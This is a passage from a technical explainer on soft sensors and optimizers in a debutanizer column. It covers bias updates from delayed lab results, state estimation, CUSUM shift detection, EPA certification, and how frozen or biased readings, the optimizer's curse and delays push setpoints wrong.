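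| Tuesday 22:00 | The result is 0.9, against an estimate of 0.8 | +0.35 | 0.85 |

The three corrections leave errors of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 mol%. But the first correction comes 16 hours after the fault, and the butane is off specification for nearly all of that time. The butane then stays at the limit for another 12 hours. The Monday 10:00 result is misleading because it arrives during the fault but describes the column before the fault.

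A larger α removes the error sooner but also copies more of each result's random error into the bias. King gives about 0.35 as a typical α, and Rockwell Automation's default is 0.5. King calculates that the update multiplies the variance of the error by 1 + α², but this counts only the latest result. Earlier results also leave some of their error in the bias, and including them gives a factor of 1 + α/(2 − α) if the errors are independent. The next table applies this to the example, where the soft sensor's own random error is 0.08 mol%.

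| α | Results needed to cut an error of 0.4 mol% to 0.1 | Random error of the corrected estimate, mol% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0.080 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 0.086 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.124 |

If nothing has gone wrong, every bias update makes the estimate slightly worse. Friedman (2008), in *To b(ias) or not to b(ias)?*, therefore argues against correcting the bias every day, whenever a result arrives. He considers never correcting it equally bad, because instruments lose their calibration.

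Rockwell Automation's software also limits the damage from bad results. It ignores results that are outside a set range, arrive too late or differ too much from the previous one. It also caps the bias and can phase in each change gradually to avoid a sudden jump at the controller. These limits must be set carefully, because a real fault can look like a bad result. If the example software rejected any change of more than 0.3 mol%, it would discard Monday's 22:00 result, the first evidence of the fault. A rejected result should raise an alarm, and the laboratory should repeat the analysis.

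### Matching each result to the right estimate

It is easy to mistakenly compare the laboratory result with the estimate at the time of reporting, because that estimate is the one on the screen. Suppose the soft sensor is exactly right, and pentanes rise from 0.6 mol% at 06:00 to 0.8 at 10:00, when the laboratory reports 0.6 for the 06:00 sample. The result matches the 06:00 estimate, so the bias should stay the same. If the result is compared with the 10:00 estimate instead, the difference is −0.2 and the bias falls by 0.1. The soft sensor then reads 0.1 mol% low, so the optimizer lets the true value rise to 0.9 and uses up half of its back-off.

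A wrong draw time has a similar but smaller effect. If pentanes are rising by 0.15 mol% an hour, a 40-minute error creates a false difference of 0.1 mol%. The software also has to allow for the butane's 15 minutes in the vessel, as the engineer did when building the model. Averaging the estimates over half an hour reduces the effect of small timing errors.

Comparing the estimate with an online analyser requires the same alignment. During a disturbance, the soft sensor responds before the analyser, so the two differ even if both are working properly. King recommends delaying and smoothing a copy of the estimate until it responds like the analyser, then comparing the two. The controller still uses the original, faster estimate.

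The other common mistake is to count the same error more than once, which can happen when a technician draws a new sample before the correction from the previous one takes effect. Suppose that on Monday evening, in addition to the routine 18:00 sample, the operators suspect a problem and ask for extra samples at 19:00 and 20:00. All three show 1.2 mol%, and the stored estimate for each time is 0.8 mol%.

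| Result arrives | Using the stored estimate: difference and new bias | Adding the current bias to the model's output: difference and new bias |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 0.4, +0.20 | 0.4, +0.20 |
| 23:00 | 0.4, +0.40 | 0.2, +0.30 |
| 00:00 | 0.4, +0.60 | 0.1, +0.35 |

In the middle column, the second result happens to bring the bias to the right value, and the third pushes it 0.2 mol% too high. The optimizer then makes the butane purer than necessary and loses throughput. The last column shows the effect of applying each correction retrospectively to the estimates that later results will be compared with, a remedy King also describes. The software can do this by storing the model's uncorrected output and adding the current bias when a result arrives.

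The example's normal schedule avoids the problem because each result arrives 8 hours before the next draw. Other plants have less time between a result and the next sample. *The importance of first-principles, model-based steady-state gain calculations in model predictive control* (Tran, Varvarezos and Nasir, 2005) describes the traditional approach to quality control, in which operators received results 4 hours late and 4 hours apart. If a plant draws samples every 2 hours and gets results after 5 hours, it draws two more samples before each correction. With α = 0.5 and stored estimates, a soft sensor that reads 0.4 mol% low would swing to 0.3 mol% high before gradually settling.

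Software can also apply the same laboratory result more than once, because the last value stays in its input until another arrives. Rockwell Automation's software has a setting that triggers an update only when the value changes by a minimum amount. This setting can miss a new result that equals the old one, so a unique sample number is a safer trigger.

### What a bias can't correct

A bias can hide an instrument fault and then cause an error once the fault is repaired. Suppose the tray thermometer reads 2 °C high, which makes the estimate 0.2 mol% too high, and the updates gradually bring the bias to −0.2 mol%. When a technician recalibrates the thermometer, the bias stays at −0.2 mol%, so the estimate immediately becomes 0.2 mol% too low. The optimizer then moves the true value up to the limit of 1.0 mol%. The plant should reset or recalculate the bias whenever someone repairs an instrument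 that feeds the soft sensor.

A bias also can't correct a wrong gain. The fitted model in the previous section read 0.3 mol% too low after a cut in reflux at constant temperature. Adding a bias of 0.3 mol% corrects the estimate at that operating point, but the model still predicts that less reflux makes the butane purer, which can lead the optimizer to cut reflux again.

People also have to maintain the updates. In the first six months of advanced control at the Petronas refinery in Melaka, Malaysia, Tran and colleagues recorded one incident of off-specification product, which lasted 4 hours. They attributed it to an operator who hadn't been trained to maintain the soft sensor calculation. The refinery gave operators more training in the bias program, and Tran and colleagues recommended checking that routine results reach the system.

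### Two debutanizers with one shared analyser

*Soft sensor design for the optimisation of parallel debutaniser columns* (Küsel, Wiid and Craig, 2020) describes a harder version of the alignment problem at the South African company Sasol. Two debutanizers run in parallel, and the limit is again on pentanes and similar hydrocarbons in the butane. Technicians sample each column's overhead product only three times a week. The two products mix and pass through two more columns, which remove ethane and propane. The laboratory samples the final butane every 8 hours, and an analyzer measures it every 20 minutes.

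The analyser reads well below the laboratory, and the operators don't trust it. The team rescaled its readings to match the laboratory's, then used them for the bias update because they are more frequent and have reliable times. The calculation works as follows:

1. Mix the two columns' estimates in proportion to their overhead flows.
2. Delay and average the mixture to imitate the vessels between the columns and the analyser.
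3. Adjust for the propane that leaves on the way.
4. Compare the result with the rescaled analyser reading.
5. Divide the correction between the two soft sensors in proportion to their flows.

The software also checks each update for normal operation and an excessive rate of change before applying it.

Over about 11 days, the combined estimate had a correlation of 0.71 with the analyser. The separate estimates had correlations of only 0.46 and 0.38 with their own irregular samples. No bias correction was running then, so the comparison supports the time alignment but doesn't show that bias updates improve the estimates. Correlation also ignores a constant offset, the error a bias update is meant to remove.

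Dividing the correction by flow can also leave the individual soft sensors wrong even when the mixture estimate is right. Suppose the flows are equal, the first soft sensor reads 0.4 mol% low and the second is correct. Ignoring the propane adjustment, the mixture estimate is 0.2 mol% low, and the updates eventually add 0.2 mol% to both soft sensors. The mixture estimate is then right, but the first soft sensor still reads 0.2 mol% low and the second now reads 0.2 mol% high. Only samples from the individual columns can reveal these errors.

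### State estimation with delayed results

A fixed α gives every result the same weight. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a model with noisy measurements, calculates the weight from the uncertainties. For the bias alone, it keeps track of a variance *P*, which describes how uncertain the bias is. Between samples the bias may wander, which adds a variance *Q*. When a result arrives, the filter uses

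α = *P*/(*P* + *R*),

where *R* is the variance of the random difference between laboratory and soft sensor. It then reduces *P* to (1 − α)*P*. With regular samples, α settles at the value for which α²/(1 − α) = *Q*/*R*.

In the example, *R* is 0.08² + 0.05² = 0.0089. If the bias typically changes by 0.067 mol% in 12 hours, *Q* is 0.0045, half of *R*, and α settles at 0.5. If it changes by only 0.041 mol%, α settles at 0.35. An engineer can therefore choose α by measuring how much the bias has changed in past data. If a missed sample leaves a gap of 24 hours, α rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because the bias has had more time to change since the last estimate.

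A full state estimator corrects more than the bias. Its state can include the compositions on several trays or the pentanes in the feed, and a process model describes how these change. It handles a late result in four steps:

1. Each minute, predict the state with the model, correct it with the new instrument readings, and store everything.
2. When a laboratory result arrives, return to the stored state at the time of the draw.
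3. Correct that state with the result, using weights like the one above.
4. Rerun the model from then to the present with the stored readings.

For a result 4 hours old, step 4 takes 240 one-minute steps, which a computer can usually finish well within one optimizer cycle. The method avoids both timing mistakes because it compares each result with the state at the time the sample was drawn and recalculates everything that followed. It also works when an urgent sample overtakes a routine one, since the estimator can return to the earlier draw and repeat the calculation. The main drawbacks are that someone has to build and maintain the model, and that one bad result can distort several states at once.

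The estimator also calculates the uncertainty of its bias estimate. In the example, with α at 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.067 mol% for the time of the last draw and 0.10 mol% for 16 hours later. These figures are only as accurate as *Q* and *R*, and neither allows for a sudden fault.

### Detecting a lasting shift

One result can't separate a small lasting error from random variation, but a series of results can. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the differences over time, much like the Page–Hinkley test at Naantali. For the example, divide each difference between the laboratory and the soft sensor by its normal standard deviation, 0.094 mol%, and call the result *z*. The chart keeps two sums:

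*C*⁺ (new) = max(0, *C*⁺ (old) + *z* − *k*)

*C*⁻ (new) = max(0, *C*⁻ (old) − *z* − *k*)

A CUSUM chart signals a shift when either of its sums exceeds a threshold *h*. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance *k* is half the shift the chart should detect, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. Engineers often combine this value with *h* = 5.

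For these settings, the statistics software vendor SigmaXL calculates that a one-standard-deviation shift takes 10.38 samples to detect on average. This is consistent with a rough check. Each result adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the sum on average, so the sum reaches 5 after about ten results. At two samples a day, detection takes 5.2 days, plus the 4-hour wait for the last result. False alarms come once every 465 samples, or about every eight months. Larger shifts are faster to detect. The other rows in this table use a standard approximation.

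| Shift, mol% | In standard deviations | Average number of results | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | About 34 | 17 |
| 0.094 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | About 4 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 4.3 | About 2 | 1 |

Five days is a long time for an optimizer with a back-off of 0.2 mol%, because if the soft sensor reads 0.094 mol% low and the bias stays fixed, the true value exceeds the limit about 9% of the time, compared with 0.6% normally. Starting both sums at 2.5 instead of zero cuts the average delay in detecting a shift that is already present to 6.35 samples, but causes slightly more false alarms. This head start is useful after maintenance, when a new error is more likely.

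The chart must use the uncorrected estimate, or at least one with a fixed bias. If the bias is instead updated with α = 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation leaves average differences of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Once *k* is subtracted from each, the sum would normally stay near 0.5 and never approach 5. All these figures assume independent errors. If a change in the feed affects several results in a row, the chart will raise more false alarms.

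King also uses the chart to make the correction. A plain running total of the differences stays roughly level when the errors are only random, and when there is a bias, its slope equals the bias. In his example, he measures the slope over the last six results and applies the whole correction at once. The usual update with α = 0.35 would have made 92% of the correction by then. Waiting avoids correcting for random error, but it does more harm when the error is large. In the example fault, a chart that signals after two results would leave the butane at 1.2 mol% for 28 hours instead of 16. A separate rule can cover such cases. If a single difference exceeds three standard deviations (0.28 mol%), the laboratory repeats the analysis immediately and the optimizer treats the estimate as doubtful. Random error alone would trigger this rule about twice a year.

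Change-point detection looks for the same kind of shift by dividing a whole record into segments at the points where its behaviour changes. *Soft Sensor Change Point Detection and Root Cause Analysis* (Cao, Gopaluni and Cao, 2022) applies it to six months of data from a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, at the Parkland refinery in Burnaby, Canada. The data contained 6,586 samples of ten process variables and one quality variable, taken every 30 minutes. The paper then calculates how much each input contributed to the soft sensor's output and uses causal discovery, which infers cause and effect from data, to look for the origin of each change.

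That could save an engineer time tracing a fault, but the study reports neither the detection delay nor the rate of false alarms. Cao and colleagues treat a change point in the predictions as a sign that the model may need rebuilding, but predictions also change when operators choose a new product target. Applying the method to the differences between laboratory results and estimates would separate these cases better, although it would leave far fewer data.

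### Adapting the estimate between samples

In the hours between laboratory samples, shift logs and instrument signals may already contain evidence of a change. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes ROAM, a method that uses these logs and signals. ROAM leaves the soft sensor unchanged and adds a correction that depends on five numbers, which represent a constant bias, a scaling error, a hidden change in load, a change in response speed and a change in how the model's internal state relates to the output.

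At the start of each operating period, a language model reads the logs and maintenance records. For each of the five numbers, it gives a direction, a strength and a confidence, which become the starting values of a Kalman filter. Low confidence gives a wide starting uncertainty, so later evidence counts for more. Process signals and delayed measurements of the target then update the numbers. When a delayed measurement arrives, ROAM subtracts its existing correction from the soft sensor's error to avoid double counting. A *risk gate* shrinks the correction when the evidence is weak or the situation is far from the training data.

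The team tested ROAM on a mineral thickener and on simulated penicillin production. The table gives one soft sensor's average errors on the thickener, multiplied by 1,000. Visible changes, such as a high upstream load, show in the inputs, but hidden ones, such as a failure in chemical dosing, barely do.

| Version | Hidden changes | Visible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original soft sensor | 22.96 | 0.67 |
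| With delayed measurements only | 20.46 | 0.66 |
| With process signals too, no language model | 18.47 | 0.56 |
| Full ROAM | 18.33 | 0.55 |
| ROAM without its gates | 5.31 | 0.73 |

Full ROAM reduces the error for hidden changes by 20%, but the language model contributes only about 3% of that reduction. Even without the language model, ROAM has a lower error for hidden changes than the best alternative Zong and colleagues tested, whose error was 21.45, although they credit text evidence with giving ROAM information that other adaptation methods lack. Removing the gates cuts the error for hidden changes by 71%, but makes the estimates for visible changes worse than the original soft sensor's.

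These tests are a poor guide to a plant with two laboratory results a day. Every adaptive version used delayed measurements, and the thickener data contain a true value for each minute of a 300-minute run, while the example column would get at most one result in that time. Zong and colleagues leave longer tests in closed-loop production to future work. For now, ROAM's process signals look more promising than its use of logs, and a plant would need to test them with its own sampling schedule.

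### An official test for soft sensors

Some factories and power plants may use a soft sensor to report their air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls this a predictive emission monitoring system, and its *Performance Specification 16* (2017) defines how to test one. EPA introduced the specification in 2009, and eCFR's *Appendix B to Part 60* still listed it in August 2026.

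Before the certification test, the owner finishes training the model and defines an operating envelope, which sets a minimum and maximum for each input. The test compares the model's estimates with measurements from a reference method, usually direct sampling of the gas in the stack, at low, medium and high load. A system that only reports excess emissions needs at least three runs at each load, while one that demonstrates continual compliance with a limit needs nine. The tester marks the exact start and end of every run on the record of estimates, which prevents the timing errors described above.

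The main measure is *relative accuracy*, which is the average difference plus a margin for random error, divided by the average reference value. If nine samples from the example column have an average difference of 0.05 mol% and a standard deviation of 0.094 mol%, the margin is 2.31 × 0.094/√9 = 0.07 mol%. With an average reference value of 0.8 mol%, the relative accuracy is (0.05 + 0.07)/0.8, or about 15%.

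Systems for continual compliance also have to pass three statistical tests:

- The bias test compares the average difference with the margin. Here 0.05 is less than 0.07, so the soft sensor passes, although it may have a real bias of 0.05 mol%.
- The *F*-test checks at each level whether the estimates and the reference values vary by similar amounts.
- The correlation test requires a correlation of at least 0.8 over all levels. A soft sensor that hardly responds to the process would fail it.

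After certification, the checks continue on a fixed schedule.

| When | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Every day | Check the inputs for faulty sensors |
| Every quarter, except the one with the yearly test | Average of three runs within 10% of a portable analyser or the reference method |
| Every year | Repeat the relative accuracy test |
| After replacing a critical sensor, if its output or scaling differs | Repeat the relative accuracy test |
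| After a failed audit, or a change that could significantly affect emissions | Certify the system again |

Data from outside the envelope don't count as valid, and the owner needs EPA approval before using substitute values for a failed sensor. Changes such as new operating modes can require recertification. A plant that applied the same rule to its own soft sensors would have good reason to retest them after switching on a learned optimizer.

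The scheme's envelope limits each input separately, so it accepts unusual combinations of ordinary values. Testing at three loads may not reveal this problem, because many inputs change together with load. The example soft sensor could pass at all three loads and still be wrong when the optimizer cuts reflux at a constant tray temperature. An engineer who adapts the scheme should add step tests and a limit on the Mahalanobis distance.

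## How wrong feedback becomes a setpoint move

A wrong reading or estimate harms the plant only when something acts on it, and the example optimizer acts every 5 minutes. Wrong moves can come from a constant offset, a frozen reading, random errors among the options it compares, or a delay before a move shows its effect. The control room displays may look normal in each case.

### A thermocouple that reads low

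Suppose the thermocouple on the example column's tray starts to read 4 °C low just after 06:00 on Monday. This is the fault that the bias updates in the previous section took more than a day to correct. The soft sensor adds 0.10 mol% of pentanes per degree, so its estimate drops from 0.8 to 0.4 mol%, although the butane hasn't changed. The optimizer calculates that it has 0.4 mol% to spare and cuts the reflux, which saves energy and makes room for more feed. The tray warms, and the moves stop when the estimate returns to 0.8 mol%.

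| | Before the fault | Just after it | After the optimizer's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| True tray temperature, compared with average | 0 °C | 0 °C | +3 °C |
| Displayed tray temperature, compared with average | 0 °C | −4 °C | −1 °C |
| Reflux-to-feed ratio, compared with average | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Estimated pentanes, mol% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| True pentanes, mol% | 0.8 | 0.8 | **1.2** |
| Mahalanobis distance, *D*² | 0 | 101 | 6.8 |

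At the end, the butane is off specification, but no display shows it. The displayed temperature and the ratio are both within one standard deviation of their averages, and the estimate is exactly on target.

The last row shows that the optimizer's moves also remove the evidence of the fault. Right after the fault, the low temperature at an ordinary reflux ratio is far outside the validity domain, which has a distance limit of 9.2. The optimizer then lowers the ratio until it fits the false temperature, and the distance falls back below the limit. Making the distance a constraint adds to the harm, because the quickest way to satisfy the constraint is to cut the reflux. A sudden jump in the distance is better used as a trigger to stop the optimizer.

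A slow drift of 0.5 °C a week causes no jump, but it lowers the estimate by 0.05 mol% a week, and the optimizer keeps returning the estimate to 0.8 mol%. Laboratory results keep the remaining error near 0.01 mol% if there are two a day and half of each difference goes into the bias. A similar drift in the pressure drop measurement would be more dangerous because no laboratory checks it.

*Model Predictive Control of Once Through Steam Generator Steam Quality* (Qi, Shukeir and Kadali, 2015) describes such an error at the Canadian oil company Suncor, in boilers that heat water in six parallel tubes. The steam quality, which is the share of the water that leaves as vapour, should stay below 80% because solids otherwise build up in the tubes. The laboratory measures it every six hours, and soft sensors estimate it in between from flows and temperatures. Over three days, the temperature transmitters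 on all six tubes drifted together, and one tube's estimate moved by 2 percentage points while the laboratory samples showed no such change. The plant later ran at an average of 77.6%, so a 2-point error would have used up most of the 2.4-point margin below the limit.

To correct this, the team had the MPC control the difference between each tube's reading and the average of all six. An error common to all the tubes cancels out, so the false movement fell below 0.5 points. A separate estimate based on water flows sets the overall level. The method depends on the transmitters drifting together. If only one drifts, five-sixths of its error remains in that tube's difference.

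### A pressure drop that stays at 22 kPa

Suppose the pressure-drop reading freezes at 22.0 kPa at 10:00, for example because the gateway holds its last value. The optimizer may raise the feed by at most 2 t/h in each cycle. Each extra t/h, with matching increases in reflux and steam, adds 0.75 kPa to the true pressure drop by the next cycle, so the step limit keeps the true pressure drop from rising faster than 0.3 kPa a minute.

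| Time | Pressure drop shown, kPa | True pressure drop, kPa | New feed setpoint, t/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 102 |
| 10:10 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 104 |
| 10:15 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 106 |
| 10:20 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 108 |
| 10:25 | 22.0 | **28.0** | 110 |
| 10:30 | 22.0 | **29.5** | 112 |

The column floods about two minutes after the last row. With a working transmitter, the optimizer would have made the same first three moves and then almost stopped at 10:20, with 0.5 kPa of room left. Because the transmitter is frozen, the optimizer calculates 5 kPa of room every time and keeps moving the setpoint. Without the step limit, it could use all 5 kPa in each cycle, and the column would flood after the second move.

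An optimizer that predicts the pressure drop may be able to detect the wrong reading. Its prediction for 10:10 was 23.5 kPa, but the reading was 22.0 kPa. However, many controllers treat the latest mismatch as a change in the process and use it to correct their model. Here, that correction makes the column appear easier to run than it is.

Flooding starts abruptly. Dzyacky (2010), in *Distillation Column Flooding Predictor*, reports tests on a pilot column at the University of Texas that separated cyclohexane from heptane. The column ran steadily at 7.03 gallons a minute and flooded at 7.11, an increase of 1.1% (given as 2% in the report). The pressure drop rose from 26.5 to 60.4 inches of water (6.6 to 15.0 kPa), and the cyclohexane in the top product fell from 53.2% to 49.8%. Full-size columns can be just as sensitive. PTQ's *Revamps 2024 Issue* (2024) describes tests on a refinery's crude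 oil tower in which raising the inlet temperature by 5 °F (2.8 °C) caused flooding.

*Understanding how distillation trays work* (Lieberman, 2018) explains why flooding is so abrupt. Liquid leaves each tray through a side channel, the downcomer, where it forms a column of foam. The pressure of the vapour below the tray pushes this foam up. Once the downcomer is full, the foam backs up onto the tray above. Its weight increases the pressure drop across that tray, which pushes the foam higher still, and the flooding spreads up the tower. Vapour also carries droplets of heavier liquid up from tray to tray, which makes the top product less pure.

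The usual response to a worse product is to add reflux and steam. Lieberman warns that beyond a certain point, adding either makes the separation worse. Course slides by Al-Kubaisi describe the same effect as a test for flooding. If an operator adds reflux to cool the top of the tower and the top gets hotter, the top tray is flooded.

On the example column, the frozen pressure drop reading and the soft sensor's error reinforce each other. Suppose flooding sends heavier liquid upwards and warms the tray by 4 °C. The estimate rises to 1.2 mol%, and the optimizer raises the reflux-to-feed ratio by 0.08, which the frozen reading still appears to allow. The soft sensor subtracts 0.05 mol% for each 0.01 increase in the ratio, so the estimate returns to 0.8 mol% while the actual butane content rises.

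This sequence can happen without machine learning. The pilot column's ordinary temperature controllers also added reflux and steam whenever the feed rose. Dzyacky's software instead cut the reboiler heat briefly by 5% when it recognized the pattern of readings that comes before a flood, and the column then ran at 7.45 gallons a minute without flooding. Dzyacky developed the software himself, and the evidence for this remedy comes mainly from the pilot plant because four later trials at commercial plants turned out to be on unsuitable columns.

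### The optimizer's curse

A soft sensor with no fault and no average error can also mislead an optimizer. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because the highest estimate tends to reflect both a good option and an overestimate.

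Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write *V* for an estimate and μ for the true value, *c* for the chosen option and *b* for the one that is truly best. Then

*V*(*c*) − μ(*c*) ≥ *V*(*c*) − μ(*b*) ≥ *V*(*b*) − μ(*b*).

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than *b*, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than *c*. The last expression averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first averages zero or more.

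The size of the effect depends on the number of options. The next table shows Smith and Winkler's figures scaled to an error standard deviation of 0.1. The figures assume equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors.

| Options compared | Average amount by which the chosen one looks too good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

Suppose the example optimizer compares ten combinations of feed, reflux and steam that would all earn the same profit and give 0.95 mol% of pentanes. Its pentane predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 mol%. The lowest of the ten predictions is then about 0.80 mol% on average, which meets the target. The optimizer picks that combination, and the real back-off is 0.05 mol% instead of 0.2 mol%, even though every instrument is working correctly.

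The chosen option is overestimated most when all the options are equally good. If they really differ, the best one is chosen more often and luck matters less. For three options one standard deviation apart, the chosen one is overestimated by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for three equal options. The original article gave only 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007, so the curse fades more slowly than the article suggested.

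The curse is also weaker when the predictions share an error. A thermocouple that reads low makes all ten combinations look purer by the same amount, so it doesn't favour any of them, though the error still reaches the plant as a bias. Neighbouring setpoints probably share most of their prediction error, so the curse is small. It grows when an optimizer searches many very different operating points, especially where data are thin and the errors are large and unrelated.

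Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each prediction sceptically and move it towards what was expected beforehand. For normal distributions, the corrected prediction is

*m* + (*prediction* − *m*) × τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where *m* is the prior average, τ the standard deviation of real differences between options and σ that of the prediction errors. If *m* is 0.95 mol% and τ and σ are both 0.1, a prediction of 0.80 becomes 0.875 mol%, and the optimizer rejects it. If σ is the same for all options, their order doesn't change, but the check against the limit becomes honest. If σ is larger for unfamiliar operating points, the correction also moves those down the ranking.

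Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probabilities. He proposes choosing the option that can tolerate the largest error and still meet the requirement. In the example, this means dividing each combination's distance to the limit by its likely error and choosing the highest result. A combination predicted at 0.80 mol% with a likely error of 0.1 gives (1.0 − 0.80)/0.1 = 2, while one predicted at 0.85 with a likely error of 0.05 gives 3, so the method chooses the second. A year of laboratory results gives a plant reasonable figures for either method near its usual operating points, but poor ones elsewhere.

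For a policy that maps readings straight to setpoints, the selection happens during training rather than while the policy runs. Training in a learned simulator, as at Big West, favours any behaviour that scores well there, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong.

### Corrections repeated too early

Suppose the plant replaces the soft sensor with an online analyser whose values are 15 minutes old. Pentanes are at 1.0 mol%, and raising the reflux ratio by 0.04 at constant tray temperature would bring them to 0.8 mol%. A policy that uses only the latest value raises the reflux ratio setpoint by 0.04 in every cycle until that value changes.

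| Minute | Analyser, latest value only | Change in ratio | Analyser, pending moves counted | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | +0.04 | 1.0 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 1.0 | +0.04 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | +0.04 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | −0.04 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 35 | 0.6 | −0.04 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 40 | 1.0 | +0.04 | 0.8 | 0 |
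| 45 | **1.4** | +0.12 | 0.8 | 0 |

By minute 10, the policy has commanded three times the reflux needed. It then overcorrects the other way, and each swing is larger than the one before. The same double counting spoiled the bias updates in the previous section, but here it moves valves.

MPC avoids it by predicting the effect of moves it has already made, while simpler controllers move slowly. In this example, the swings die out if each correction is less than about 62% of the displayed error. The soft sensor also helps because it uses the reflux ratio directly and responds within a minute.

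The delay can also come from the process. Walls and furniture store heat, so a change in a building's heating may take hours to show fully in the room temperature. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) gives the policy a forecast of how heat already stored will make the temperature drift, so the policy can separate the effect of a new action from changes already under way.

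Laboratory results are the extreme case. If the latest result is a direct input, the example policy can repeat the same correction 144 times before the next result arrives. A result should therefore enter as a bias update or with its age.

### What a single setpoint leaves out

A policy outputs a plain number, such as a reflux of 80 t/h, which looks the same whether the evidence behind it is good or poor. Some reinforcement-learning methods produce a probability distribution over actions, but its spread mainly controls how much the policy explores during training and doesn't measure doubt about the readings. Plants normally run the policy with the spread removed.

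A policy that receives only current readings cannot distinguish a real reading of 22.0 kPa from one frozen at that value, so it must respond to both in the same way, however well it was trained. MPC has this limit too.

*Observation history* removes the ambiguity in some cases. By 10:30 in the frozen example, the feed setpoint has risen by 10 t/h and the pressure drop reading has not changed, a pattern that a working column would never produce. A policy can use this pattern only if its training included frozen signals. Otherwise, the history mostly helps it account for normal hidden states, such as stored heat. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses history this way for buildings. Its policy has an internal memory and is trained on buildings with many different properties. The policy outputs small changes to the thermostat setpoint, clipped to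 a safe comfort range, which also limits the damage from a wrong estimate of the building's state.

*Noise in training* makes a policy respond less to any single reading, much as Smith and Winkler's correction does. But designers usually add noise that averages zero, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) did with a simulated distillation column. Such noise doesn't prepare a policy for a thermocouple that always reads 4 °C low. If the policy adjusts setpoints step by step, a weaker response only delays the error, because small corrections in the same direction eventually add up to the full 0.4 mol%.

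*An uncertainty estimate*, such as the spread of an ensemble, can widen the back-off or trigger a fallback. It helps when the fault makes the inputs look unusual. The frozen 22.0 kPa is an ordinary value, so the spread may be small even though the move is wrong.

### Experiments with degraded readings

Several groups have tested learned controllers with bad readings, all in simulation. The results for random noise are fairly good. *Combined Particle Swarm Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Water Level Control* (2025) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 m to the level of a simulated reservoir, and the controller stayed stable and settled in under 2 minutes. In a comparison without noise, the controller settled in 1.8 minutes during high inflow, while an ordinary PID controller took more than 6.

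*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compared several learning algorithms with a standard linear controller on a simulated system whose output at first moves the wrong way. After a step disturbance, the algorithm TD3 returned the output to within 2% of its target in 3.5 seconds, while the linear controller took 6.0. With measurement noise added, all the controllers remained stable. TD3 kept the output steadiest, while TD-MPC2, which plans ahead with a learned model, produced larger variations. So a controller that uses a learned model isn't necessarily safer than one without when the readings are noisy.

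Two results from outside the process industries suggest why noise does so little harm. In *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), noise did not make a simulated electric vehicle follow its path less accurately until it exceeded the level used in training. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) controlled the simulated flow around a cylinder with a simple rule based on one sensor. Noise equal to 59% of the signal's normal variation reduced the benefit by only about 5%. The second study scored every run on the true forces instead of the noisy readings. Tests of a supervisory optimizer also need to be scored on true values, or the thermocouple example would count as a perfect result.

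Lasting errors are harder to handle. In *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025), a learned controller coped with gyroscope noise at a setting of 0.1 degrees a second but failed with drift until the team reduced the drift setting to 0.0001. Drift was clearly the harder fault, though the factor of 1,000 isn't a direct comparison because the two settings describe different quantities.

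The most favourable evidence on systematic errors comes from urban drainage. *Evaluation of uncertain signals' impact on deep reinforcement learning-based real-time control strategy* (2022) simulated random and systematic errors in water-level signals. The learned controller's performance varied 15–82% less than that of conventional rules, and the study concludes that the controller could be used reliably in safety-critical systems. Low variation is not enough to support that conclusion, because a controller that a biased sensor pushes towards overflow in every run would also produce similar results from run to run.

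A wrong action doesn't always lead to a bad outcome. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) compared a simulated building controller's decisions with those it would have made from true values. Without drift, 1.2% of decisions differed. At eight times the nominal drift, 7.0% did, but energy use and comfort hardly changed. With 20% of the readings missing, 3.9% differed. None of the 48 combinations of policy and fault crossed the study's preset thresholds for a material effect. Surprisingly, the versions with filtering or fault detection did worse at the highest drift, with 8.6% of decisions wrong and more than twice the loss of comfort. The study restricts its conclusion to this controller and these thresholds. The conclusion probably wouldn't hold for the example column, where the most profitable point lies on two limits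 and about 4% more feed is enough to cause flooding.

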